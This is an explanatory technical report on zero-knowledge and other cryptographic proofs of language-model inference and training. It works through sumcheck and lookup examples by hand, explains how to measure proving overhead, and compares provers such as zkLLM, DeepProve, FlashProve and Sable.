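# The cost of proving AI computations, and whether frontier-scale models can be proved

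## What is proved, and why does proving cost more than computing?

A cryptographic proof of an AI computation is a file that lets one party check that another ran a particular computation correctly, without repeating it. Such proofs are in demand because most AI runs on somebody else's computers. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model cannot tell from the reply whether the advertised model wrote it or a routing service swapped in a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes proofs of inference (the running of a finished model) as a remedy, and as a possible tool for verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

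*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists ways to check an AI computation that take less computing than a proof: trusted hardware, which requires trusting the chip vendor; replicated execution, which needs one honest provider among several; and fingerprints of a model's internal activity, which give only statistical evidence. A proof needs none of that trust and usually takes seconds to check, but it is slow to produce. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving open-weight language models on one graphics processor (GPU), reports proofs that take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in the system's own serving software. For one step of fine-tuning, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the factor at about a thousand.

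### The two claims

The first kind of claim is that a committed model produced a given output from a given input, which is a claim about inference. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write it as the equation f(x) − y = 0, where the input x and the output y are public and the model's weights, hidden inside f, may stay secret. A language model needs a longer statement. Solberg's statement includes the weights, the prompt, the generated tokens (words or pieces of words), the rules for choosing tokens and for stopping, and a random number from the client that settles any randomness in choosing tokens. Without the stopping rule, every cut-off answer would also count as valid.

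In the second kind, which concerns training, the prover shows that the new weights came from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed settings. For a single training step, this covers the forward pass through the model, the backward pass that computes how each weight should change, and the update. Some systems prove less, for instance only that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor chose.

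In the systems that prove a whole computation, either claim usually concerns an integer version of the model. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them, so the same prompt can give slightly different results on different runs. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the integer version is not the model the provider serves, and that an honest provider cannot produce a proof if its floating-point output drifts from the integer version's. Solberg's answer is to serve the integer model itself, though its output can differ from the original model's. On a standard text set, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

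### The computation underneath

A language model's computation is mostly matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a row of numbers for every token and multiplies it by matrices of weights, which are the model's parameters. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which is called prefill. It then generates the reply one token at a time, which is called decoding, because each new token depends on the one before.

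A prover can treat prefill and decoding alike. Once the reply's tokens are known, a single parallel pass over the prompt and reply gives the same values that decoding produced one token at a time. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens and a reply of 97, Solberg's method proves one pass over 4,096 positions, because the last token is never fed back into the model. Proving a generated reply is therefore similar to proving prefill, even though the provider had to generate the reply slowly.

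Without proving, a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a small part of the network, N counts only the parameters that the token uses. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 400 billion parameters, but per token it uses roughly 17 billion and performs about 34 billion operations.

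Training adds the backward pass, which needs two matrix products of the same size for each one in the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and the other finds how it depends on the weights. The total is then about 6 operations per parameter per token, or 6ND for a model with N active parameters trained on D tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The counts for the forward pass and for training both leave out the attention scores, which compare each token with all earlier ones and therefore grow with the square of the sequence length. In Solberg's proofs of 16,384 tokens, attention is already about half of the work.

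### The parts of a proof

The prover makes the proof and the verifier checks it. For an AI API, the provider would be the prover and the customer would be the verifier. A proof system is sound if any efficient prover has only a very small probability of getting a false statement accepted. With a sound system, a provider that skipped ten layers to save money would almost certainly fail the check, whatever it sent as proof.

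The witness is the full set of intermediate values that the prover must account for, such as the output of every layer for every token. The prover expresses these values in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. This is usually the integers modulo a prime p, where counting past p − 1 returns to zero. Solberg's prime is 2,130,706,433, so a weight of −3 becomes 2,130,706,430.

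A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a large body of data, so a provider that publishes one for its weight matrices cannot change them afterward. An opening is a later proof of what the committed data contains at a chosen point, such as the value of one weight matrix at a position the verifier picked. Anthropic and its collaborators built a prover called FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment serves roughly 16 million requests. The client downloads 6.5 MB for the commitment and about 18.8 MB for the proof of each 1,024-token request.

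A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the hidden data, so the customer learns only that the committed weights produced the answer. Proofs do not automatically have this property, and Sable's lack it. Each Sable proof opens every column of weights at 153 random places out of about 4.2 million, and linear algebra can reconstruct a column from half of its places. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the entire model. This rules Sable out for closed models but does no harm when the weights are already public.

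### A matrix product checked by hand

Most large-model provers are built around sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about a sum of very many terms to a claim about a polynomial's value at one point. A 2 by 2 matrix product is enough to show how this works.

Suppose a layer receives two tokens, each described by two numbers. The activations A have rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the weights B have rows (1, 5) and (2, 3). Their product C has rows (4, 13) and (11, 27). Each entry is a sum over an inner index k that takes the values 0 and 1:

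C(i, j) = A(i, 0) · B(0, j) + A(i, 1) · B(1, j)

The bottom right entry, for example, is 3 · 5 + 4 · 3 = 27. All arithmetic from here on is modulo 101.

The prover and verifier first turn each matrix into a polynomial that returns the matrix entries when its variables are 0 or 1, but that also has values everywhere else. The course notes of ZKDL Camp build one from four values in the same way. Here the polynomials are:

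- A(x, k) = 2 + x − k + 2xk
- B(k, y) = 1 + k + 4y − 3ky
- C(x, y) = 4 + 7x + 9y + 7xy

This helps because two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. The lecture slides *Lecture 3* state the precise bound, known as the Schwartz–Zippel lemma: two different polynomials of total degree d agree at a random point with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Checking one random point can therefore replace checking all four entries of C.

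Say the verifier picks x = 3 and y = 5. The claimed product gives C(3, 5) = 175, which is 74 modulo 101. If the product is right, then A(3, 0) · B(0, 5) + A(3, 1) · B(1, 5) must also be 74.

Now comes the round of sumcheck. The prover leaves k as a variable and sends the polynomial

g(k) = A(3, k) · B(k, 5) = (5 + 5k)(21 − 14k) = 4 + 35k + 31k²

The verifier adds g(0) = 4 and g(1) = 70 and gets 74, as it should. It then picks a random value for k, say 2, and computes g(2) = 198, which is 97 modulo 101. The claim about the sum is now a claim about the product of two single values, A(3, 2) · B(2, 5) = 97. The true values are 15 and 94, and their product is 1,410, which is also 97 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

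If a prover reported 28 instead of 27, the claimed C(3, 5) would become 190, which is 89 modulo 101. The prover would then need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 89, which the honest g does not satisfy. The prover could send 4 + 50k + 31k², which does, but at k = 2 this gives 26 while the matrices give 97, and the mismatch exposes the error. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so once the claim about C(3, 5) is false, the error goes undetected with probability at most 2/101. Real provers make that chance negligible by drawing the random values from a much larger field. Solberg's field has about 2¹²⁴ elements.

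In the toy example, a prover that reported 128 instead of 27 would pass every time, because the two numbers are equal modulo 101. A proof over a small field must therefore also show that no value has wrapped around the modulus. In Solberg's model, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers stays below 2²⁹, which is less than the prime, and every relation in the proof comes with a similar bound.

One round was enough here because the inner index had two values. A sum over 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left, so a layer 4,096 numbers wide takes twelve. In a real network, where the verifier does not hold A or B, the value of B comes from an opening of the weight commitment. The value of A becomes a new claim about the previous layer, and the process repeats back to the input tokens. ZKProof (2020) points out that sumcheck by itself is neither zero-knowledge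 nor short in the sense that matters here, but that combining it with commitments provides both properties. The prover can also derive each random value by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the two parties don't need to interact and the whole exchange becomes a file.

Proving a matrix product adds little work to computing it. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. The sumcheck used to prove the result adds a number of field operations proportional to the number of entries in the two matrices, which is about 34 million. If a neural network consisted only of matrix products, proving its computation might take little extra work.

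### Functions that are not sums of products

Between the matrix products, the model applies functions such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn attention scores into weights. Exponentials are hard to express as additions and multiplications in a finite field, so provers write all allowed input-output pairs into a fixed table and use a lookup argument, a proof that every pair in the computation appears in the table.

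Take a toy exponential, ten times e to the power −x, rounded. Its table holds the pairs (0, 10), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Suppose the network applies it to the inputs 1, 0 and 1. The verifier draws a random number, say 7, and both sides squeeze each pair into one number by adding 7 times the output to the input. The table becomes 70, 29, 9 and 3, and the three lookups become 29, 70 and 29. The prover also states how often it used each table row: once, twice, never, never. A method called LogUp then compares two sums of fractions:

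1/(Z − 29) + 1/(Z − 70) + 1/(Z − 29) = 1/(Z − 70) + 2/(Z − 29)

The left side lists the lookups, and the right side lists the table rows with their counts. A false pair such as (1, 5) would become 36 and add the term 1/(Z − 36) to the left side. No table row can match that term, so checking the equation at one random Z exposes the false pair. Sable's actual exponential table accepts about 8.4 million inputs and returns integers up to 1,024.

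LogUp has a weakness in small fields. If a prover uses the same false pair exactly p times, the p identical fractions add up to zero, so the false pair has no effect on the equation. This is a practical concern because one 16,384-token pass through Qwen2.5-32B makes about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, over three hundred times Solberg's prime. Sable therefore splits the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰ and counts each batch separately.

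### Where the extra cost comes from

Xia and colleagues name four sources of overhead in proving, and find that the one taking the most time depends on the proof system and the length of the input.

Arithmetic is the most obvious reason that proving takes more work than computing. AI chips get their speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers very quickly. Provers work with field elements, which are 31 to 64 bits wide in recent systems and about 256 bits in those that use elliptic curves, and every multiplication ends with a reduction modulo p. GPU provers run almost entirely on the chip's ordinary integer units, and until very recently they did not use the tensor cores. Soundness also requires a large field, which adds multiplications. Each element of Solberg's field is a group of four base-field numbers, so multiplying two elements by the schoolbook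 method takes sixteen base-field multiplications.

The witness is also large, because a prover must account for every layer's intermediate values, every lookup and, in training, every gradient. A normal inference run discards each layer's intermediate values as soon as the next layer has used them. Solberg's 16,384-token proof commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ field elements for a model of 32 billion parameters, or nearly twenty per parameter. For low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the main weights fixed, Xia and colleagues cite a prover that allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total to prove one step of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. The job fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

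By the 2N count, Solberg's 16,384-token pass performs about 10¹⁵ operations, so the proof commits to only one value for every 1,700 or so operations. Sumcheck keeps the number of committed values that low. But committing to each value takes far more computation than one tensor-core operation. With a hash-based commitment, the prover extends the data with an error-correcting code (Solberg's doubles its length) and hashes the result into a tree. With an elliptic-curve commitment, it computes a weighted sum of millions of curve points. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to 2²⁸ values, about 1.1 GB of data, and prove one claim about them.

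The last source of overhead is moving data. A large witness does not fit in GPU memory, so the prover has to generate it in pieces, send them to the host computer, and load them again when the verifier's random choices require openings. Alternatively, the prover can compute the pieces twice. Sable does this by passing over the model once to commit and again to prove. This saves memory because it never holds more than one layer's witness at a time, but it repeats part of the work.

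## How should proving overhead be measured?

Raw proving speeds are hard to compare. Xia and colleagues list a prover from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, a data-center GPU. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one CPU core. The first prover is almost 8,000 times faster on a model about four times as large, but it isn't clear from the speeds alone how much of the gap comes from better cryptography and how much from the GPU.

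In October 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, asked developers to instead publish the ratio of the time a computation takes with the cryptography to the time it takes without. According to PANews, Buterin argued that this ratio depends less on hardware, and that developers already know how long their own computation takes and can multiply that time by the ratio to estimate the time with cryptography. He conceded that the comparison is awkward, because running a program and proving it use different kinds of operations. The overhead factor is such a ratio, and it can change severalfold depending on which plain computation is used as the baseline.

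### The baseline

Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove one sequence of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, the last 16 of which the model generated. Solberg timed the same work on the same GPU with two servers. One is Solberg's own engine for the integer model. The other is SGLang, a widely used serving program, running the model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Dividing the proving time by each server's time, with and without the decoding that follows the first token, gives four factors for one proof:

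| Baseline | Plain time | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|
| Integer engine, prefill and decoding | 1.86 s | 50 |
| Integer engine, prefill only | 1.30 s | 71 |
| FP8 in SGLang, prefill and decoding | about 1.06 s | about 90 |
| FP8 in SGLang, prefill only | 0.46 s | about 200 |

Solberg reports two overhead figures, 50 and 90. A provider that already serves the integer model would use the 50, since it would be adding only the proof, while one that runs an ordinary FP8 service and is considering proofs would use the 90.

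Including decoding lowers the overhead factor because decoding is slow to run but adds little to the proof. The effect is large when the server decodes slowly. Solberg's engine takes 201 milliseconds per token to decode Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, about five times as long as for a dense model of similar total size. The overhead factor for that model is 41 against prefill alone and 17 with decoding included, and the lower figure is mostly due to the server's slow decoding.

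Batching affects the measured overhead even more, because a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token and can use one reading for many requests at once. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, Solberg's measurements imply that SGLang needs about 20.7 seconds when it serves one request alone, but only 1.4 seconds of GPU time per request in a batch of 32. At Sable's rate of 22.6 milliseconds per token, proving that request would take about 104 seconds, which is 5 times the figure for the lone request and 74 times the figure for the batch. The comparison with the batch is more useful because busy providers run full batches.

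Proving is faster in batches too. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives FlashProve's speed on one H100 as 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 reaches 123.31, but FlashProve's performance guide describes that setting as unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory. A provider that had to prove each request separately would therefore have an overhead factor more than six times as high as with batches of 24.

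FlashProve's published overhead factors are about 72 across runs and about 94 at the heaviest load. Pogorelec reports that both compare it with vLLM, another serving program, running the same model in FP8 on eight H100s. Song notes that the comparison is with prefill time. The factor presumably rises with load because a busy server processes more tokens per GPU-second, while the prover's speed stays the same. Both factors count GPU time, and the prover uses one GPU while the server uses eight. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds to prove, so a factor of 72 implies roughly 3.1 GPU-seconds of serving, or 0.4 seconds of clock time. Comparing clock times would therefore give a factor of about 576.

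The choice between a CPU and a GPU baseline can change the measured overhead by a factor of thousands. The preprint's proving time for Llama-3 8B is 150 seconds per token, and running the model takes about 16 billion operations per token. If a CPU core performs roughly 50 billion operations per second and a GPU roughly 400 trillion, proving takes about 470 times as long as running the model on the core and nearly 4 million times as long as running it on the GPU. Buterin's ratio is independent of hardware only if better chips speed up proving and plain computing equally, but AI chips speed up plain computing far more than proving.

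Shlomovits and Williams (2023) suggest comparing provers by energy instead of time. (Shlomovits works with a company that makes proving hardware.) In their example, a specialized machine makes 24,000 proofs per second at 1,200 watts, and an ordinary gaming GPU makes 7,000 at 350 watts. Both produce 20 proofs per joule, so the faster machine is no more energy-efficient. Dividing proofs per second by watts would also allow a fairer comparison between a CPU prover and a GPU server, but few publications on AI proofs report power.

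### A pass, a token and a reply

Proving time per token can refer to each token the model reads or each token it generates, and the two can differ greatly. zkLLM, a GPU prover from 2024, takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of Llama-2-13B over 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues divide that time by 2,048 to get 0.39 seconds per token, which is the time per token read. Proving one new token generated after that context still takes the full 803 seconds, because the new token depends on all the earlier ones.

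For a whole reply, the cost depends on whether the prover starts afresh for each token. With a prompt of P tokens and a reply of T tokens, separate proofs have to cover P positions for the first new token, P + 1 for the second, and so on. The total is

PT + T(T − 1)/2

In the earlier example of a 4,000-token prompt and a 97-token reply, separate proofs cover 392,656 positions, about 96 times the 4,096 in a single pass. When the prompt is much longer than the reply, separate proofs therefore multiply the number of positions by roughly the number of tokens in the reply.

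A whole-sequence proof needs only a single pass, because tokens in these models don't attend to later tokens, so a new token changes nothing at earlier positions. Xia and colleagues name DeepProve and zkAgent as two provers that work this way on small models. DeepProve's best speed for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) is 174 tokens per minute.

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second counts positions in the context. Solberg points out that under FlashProve's default policy, each proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a 1,024-token window. A batch of 24 windows therefore checks 24 generated tokens in about 223 seconds, or one every nine seconds. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but uses a looser test than whether the model ranked the token first. Sable proves about 44 positions per second, less than half of FlashProve's speed, but its proof covers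 every token of the reply and the stopping rule.

### Picoseconds per parameter and token

To compare provers that ran different models on different lengths of text, Solberg divides proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For zkLLM the calculation is

803 s ÷ (13 × 10⁹ parameters × 2,048 tokens) ≈ 3.02 × 10⁻¹¹ s

or 30.2 picoseconds per parameter and token. By the 2N count, this is also the proving time per two operations of plain computation. For Sable on Qwen2.5-32B the figure is 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds, and for FlashProve it is 0.56. A server has such a figure as well. SGLang's FP8 prefill of 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds works out at about 0.0035 picoseconds, and dividing Sable's 0.69 for the same sequence by that gives the factor of about 200 in the table.

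For mixture-of-experts models, the convention is to count only active parameters. FlashProve's figure of 0.56 is based on the 16.2 billion parameters that Llama 4 Maverick uses for each token. Dividing by all 400.7 billion parameters would lower the figure to 0.023, making the prover look 25 times better even though its speed would be the same.

The yardstick treats all work as proportional to parameters and tokens, but much proving work isn't. *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* found a similar problem with machine cycles as a yardstick for Ethereum programs. Proving time grows in proportion to cycles within one type of operation, but the time per cycle varies widely between types. In AI proofs, attention causes much of the distortion. Sable proves four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens at 0.48 picoseconds, but a single sequence of 16,384 tokens at 0.75. Both cases have the same parameters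 and total number of tokens, and attention accounts for the extra time. FlashProve uses a context of 1,024 tokens, which keeps its attention work small.

Mixture-of-experts models skew this measure in the other direction. Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B in 84.7 seconds, slightly faster than it proves the dense model, but that works out to 6.27 picoseconds per active parameter per token, about nine times the dense figure. Solberg attributes part of the gap to attention and to committing to all 30.5 billion weights, because neither takes less work when a token uses fewer experts.

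Measured overhead also depends on the hardware. Sable's figure is 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, but Sable used a GPU with a higher clock speed and 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as zkLLM's A100. Some of the remaining improvement may come from proving less, since zkLLM hides the weights and Sable doesn't.

Proof systems also differ in their security levels. Solberg bounds the chance that Sable's interactive proof accepts a false claim at 2⁻¹⁰³, or 103 bits of security, 30 of which come from making a forger do extra computing for each attempt. Song's prover, which checks random samples of a computation, requires 315 samples for an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ against 2⁶⁴ attempts, but only 153 for an error of 2⁻²⁰ against 2³⁰ attempts. The work of proving grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so the weaker guarantee takes about half as much. The savings can be far larger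 when a protocol doesn't rely on cryptography alone. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that also relies on an experimental finding that different models' internal activity can be told apart. It commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds to prove Llama-2-7B.

A prover can also improve its picosecond figure by proving a less accurate model. Sable's integer model has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, meaning it predicts text less well, while an FP8 version's is only 0.7% higher. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares, would recover about a third of the loss but make proofs take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384.

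### Costs outside the factor

Published proving times usually exclude the commitment to the weights, because a provider makes it once per model. This is reasonable for a busy service. FlashProve's 39-minute commitment adds roughly 0.15 milliseconds per request when spread over all the requests the service handles. Excluding the commitment would be misleading for a single audit, because zkLLM takes 986 seconds to commit to its 13-billion-parameter model, which is longer than the proof takes.

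Compilation, too, is needed only once for each machine and type of GPU. Sable's first proof took 1,530 seconds with nothing compiled, instead of 92, and Solberg leaves out the difference of about 24 minutes. Overhead factors based on GPU time also exclude the rest of the computer. FlashProve's prover uses 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory alongside its one GPU.

Some of the work falls to the customer, who has to receive and check the proof. A zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B is 183 kB and takes 2.36 seconds to verify. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB and takes 18.8 seconds to check on one CPU core. This is ten times as long as the integer engine took to run the model on a GPU, though the verifier needs neither a GPU nor the weights. A FlashProve proof takes 21 seconds to check on one CPU thread and still takes 17 seconds on 24 threads.

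A provider that adopts Sable also has to serve the integer model to everyone whose replies it may want to prove. In batches of 32, Solberg's integer engine decodes at 79% of the speed of SGLang in FP8 and takes 2.7 times as long to prefill. The slowdown applies even to requests that nobody asks the provider to prove. An overhead factor measured against the integer engine leaves out this slowdown.

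### A checklist for published figures

- What is the baseline? A useful factor comes with the serving software, the number format, the hardware and the batch size, and it is clear whether the plain time includes decoding.
- Does the factor compare clock time or GPU time? The two differ whenever the prover and the server use different numbers of GPUs.
- Does "token" mean a position the model read or a token it generated, and does one proof cover the whole reply?
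- How long was the context? A speed at 1,024 tokens doesn't carry over to 16,384.
- For a mixture-of-experts model, does the calculation use active or total parameters?
- What does a valid proof guarantee? Check the error probability, whether the weights stay hidden, and whether the proof covers the whole computation or only a sample.
- How accurate is the proved model compared with the one that customers use now?
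- Which one-off costs does the figure exclude, and how many proofs will share them?
- How large is the proof, and how long does a customer need to check it on an ordinary computer?
- Did anyone measure the number? *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), on a prover for models of up to 70 billion parameters, labels each quantity as measured, derived or projected, and states that most of its timings are single observations and that the 70-billion-parameter result is one run. Solberg's main results are averages of three runs after a warm-up.

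## How far has the cost of proving inference fallen?

In January 2023 the company Modulus Labs tested six proof systems on small neural networks in *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023). The networks were multilayer perceptrons, which alternate matrix products with an elementwise function. Five of the systems were general-purpose, such as Groth16 and Halo2. The sixth, zkCNN, was a 2021 sumcheck-based design for image-recognition networks. One perceptron took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove with zkCNN's approach. The paper puts the blowup at around 1,000, but the two timings give a ratio of only 75, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out.

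The ratio of 75 is for a tiny perceptron with no attention or softmax, so it isn't directly comparable to the overhead factors of 2026, though it looks no worse. Cao and colleagues argued for a custom prover for AI, and most of the later gains came from such provers.

### From circuits to sumcheck

The first tools for proving language model inference were compilers. ZKML and ezkl translate a trained model into a circuit for Halo2, which can prove any computation written as algebraic constraints. This is convenient, but with the simplest circuits the prover must do work for every multiplication in a matrix product, which sumcheck avoids.

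Li, Liang and Dong report in *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models* that proving a single word from a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 90 hours. They cite a Modulus Labs blog post about putting a language model on a blockchain. They don't give the hardware or the prompt length, so the figure only roughly indicates how long proving large models took at first.

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built zkLLM, which brought the largest single increase in the size of model proved. It proves matrix products with sumcheck and everything else with tlookup, a lookup argument they designed to run in parallel on a GPU. On an A100, it proves a pass of Llama-2-13B over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, using 23.1 GB of GPU memory. The proof is 188 kB and takes about four seconds to check.

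Softmax had been an obstacle because a table of every possible input to the exponential would be enormous. zkLLM's attention protocol, zkAttn, avoids such a table by using the fact that the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For example, it can split an 8-bit input into a high half and a low half, which replaces one table of 256 rows with two tables of 16. The saving grows quickly with the number of bits.

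Lookups were also taking less computation to prove. Solberg's history of lookups starts with Plookup in 2020, which compared long products. LogUp replaced the products with the sums of fractions described earlier. A 2023 method proved those sums with a chain of sumchecks, so the prover no longer had to commit to extra values that depended on the verifier's random number. This saved a lot of work for models that make billions of lookups, because committing takes heavy computation.

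Sun and colleagues measured zkLLM at about 50 times the speed of an earlier circuit compiler on the same machine. The compiler ran out of memory on models beyond 1.5 billion parameters, so the comparison for larger models uses estimated times for the compiler. The speedup reflects both zkLLM's new protocols and its GPU implementation.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *zkGPT* that their prover takes 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and is 185 times as fast as ZKML. At that ratio, ZKML would need about 67 minutes. Since zkGPT doesn't use a GPU, most of the speedup must come from better protocols. Qu and colleagues attribute it to faster proofs of the matrix products, to "constraint fusion", which reduces the work for functions such as softmax, and to "circuit squeeze", which lets more of the proof run in parallel.

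The zkPyTorch preprint, also from 2025, reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one CPU core. According to noze, the preprint describes no experimental setup, and the context length is unclear. The preprint also reports proving VGG-16, an image network with about 15 million parameters, in 2.2 seconds on one core, while Sun and colleagues credit zkCNN with proving networks of that scale in less than two minutes.

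Newer systems are not always faster. The prover in *NanoZK* (2026) still uses Halo2 circuits on a CPU. The paper measures complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128, while GPT-2's blocks are 768 wide. For that width, it projects about 68 seconds per block on a GPU, rather than the CPU used for the measurements. GPT-2 has twelve blocks, so the whole model would take nearly 14 minutes.

### Proofs of whole sequences

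*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses one proof to check the finished output in a single pass, as described earlier, instead of proving each new token separately. On CPU servers, it reaches 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. Gailly and colleagues report that this is 20 to 60 times the speed of earlier systems.

DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute, or one every 0.34 seconds. If zkGPT needs its full 21.8 seconds for every new token, DeepProve is about 63 times faster. But Xia and colleagues infer from zkGPT's matrix sizes that its proof covers 32 positions, which is 0.68 seconds per position. By that count DeepProve is only twice as fast, on a different CPU. Most of the 63-fold improvement would then come from not proving the same context again for each token, although this depends on the inferred 32.

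zkAgent, another whole-sequence prover, takes about 0.30 seconds per generated token on GPT-2 for 512 tokens, also on a CPU server. An earlier version took 0.40. The two systems use similar approaches and arrive at similar speeds, which makes both results more believable.

DeepProve's rates are peak rates, however. When Xia and colleagues ran it themselves, a proof over 64 tokens took about 270 seconds, or 4.2 seconds per token. That is about six times the published time per token for Gemma 3, probably because a short sequence spreads the fixed work over few tokens. One-off setup took another 295 to 460 seconds. Polyhedra, the company behind zkPyTorch, has also moved away from separate proofs for each token. Its *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes batch proofs that cover several tokens of Gemma 3 at once, but gives no speed that could extend the series.

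Gailly and colleagues also dispute how much of inference earlier systems proved. They describe zkLLM as covering only particular components, such as softmax, and zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. Sun and colleagues say that zkLLM proves the entire inference process, and Xia and colleagues include it among provers with end-to-end support. The disagreement affects estimates of the gain, because if zkLLM's proof is incomplete, its time understates how long a full proof would take.

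### Large models on one GPU

On 11 August 2026, Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. Its technical post reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 with a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, and 77 with a batch of four sequences of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs are 4 to 8 MiB, and a CPU checks them in well under a second.

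These are the company's own figures, which it labels alpha results. noze found no name for the proof system, no description of its field and no soundness analysis, so outsiders could not examine the claimed 100 bits of security. Nobody could rerun the benchmark at the time either. Without a published method, outsiders cannot tell which change made the prover fast.

Attestable's speeds no longer look surprising. Three months later, Solberg published Sable with its code, and its speed per parameter is within 25% of Attestable's on sequences of the same lengths. Sable runs on a GPU rated roughly equal to an H100 in Solberg's cost model. This supports Attestable's timings but not its security claims, since a faulty proof system can be just as fast as a sound one. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge and are much larger than Attestable's.

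The late-2026 provers are fast partly because they use smaller fields. zkLLM's numbers are about 255 bits long and fill eight 32-bit words each, so multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 64 word multiplications. Sable's ordinary numbers are 31 bits long, so each fits in one word and takes up an eighth of the memory of one of zkLLM's. Sable also needs larger elements for soundness, but multiplying two of those takes only 16 word multiplications.

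The gain in practice can be much smaller than these counts suggest. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block first with a 254-bit field and an elliptic-curve commitment, then with a 31-bit base field and a hash-based commitment. Proving time fell by a third, from about 14 seconds to 9.3, but the proof grew sevenfold. This is only one block in one prover, but it suggests that a smaller field gives a large speedup only if the prover is designed around it.

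### The series in one table

The last column gives picoseconds per parameter and token, counting only active parameters for FlashProve. A dash marks a missing or unreliable entry.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Reported time or speed | ps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN, in Modulus Labs' test (Jan 2023) | small perceptron | none | — | 0.6 s | — |
| Modulus Labs (by 2024) | 1.5B | one new word | — | 90 h | — |
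| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 124M | — | CPU | about 67 min, implied by zkGPT's comparison | — |
| zkLLM (2024) | OPT-125M | 2,048 | A100 | 73.9 s | 289 |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3 8B | — | one CPU core | 150 s per token | — |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124M | 32, inferred | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | — |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124M | — | CPU server | 174 tokens/min | — |
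| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270M | — | CPU server | 86 tokens/min | — |
| Attestable (Aug 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | one sequence of 16K | H100 | 53 tokens/s | 0.61 |
| Attestable (Aug 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | four of 4K | H100 | 77 tokens/s | 0.42 |
| FlashProve (late 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.2B active | 24 of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable (Nov 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | one of 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |
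| Sable (Nov 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | four of 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253.1 s | 0.48 |

The rows with a dash in the last column cannot be ranked against the others because they lack a firm token count, and several also lack hardware details. The best numerical comparison is between zkLLM's 13-billion-parameter row and the rows for FlashProve and Sable, though they differ in GPU, context length and what the proof guarantees. Attestable's figures can be placed on the same scale, but nobody outside the company can say what its proofs guarantee.

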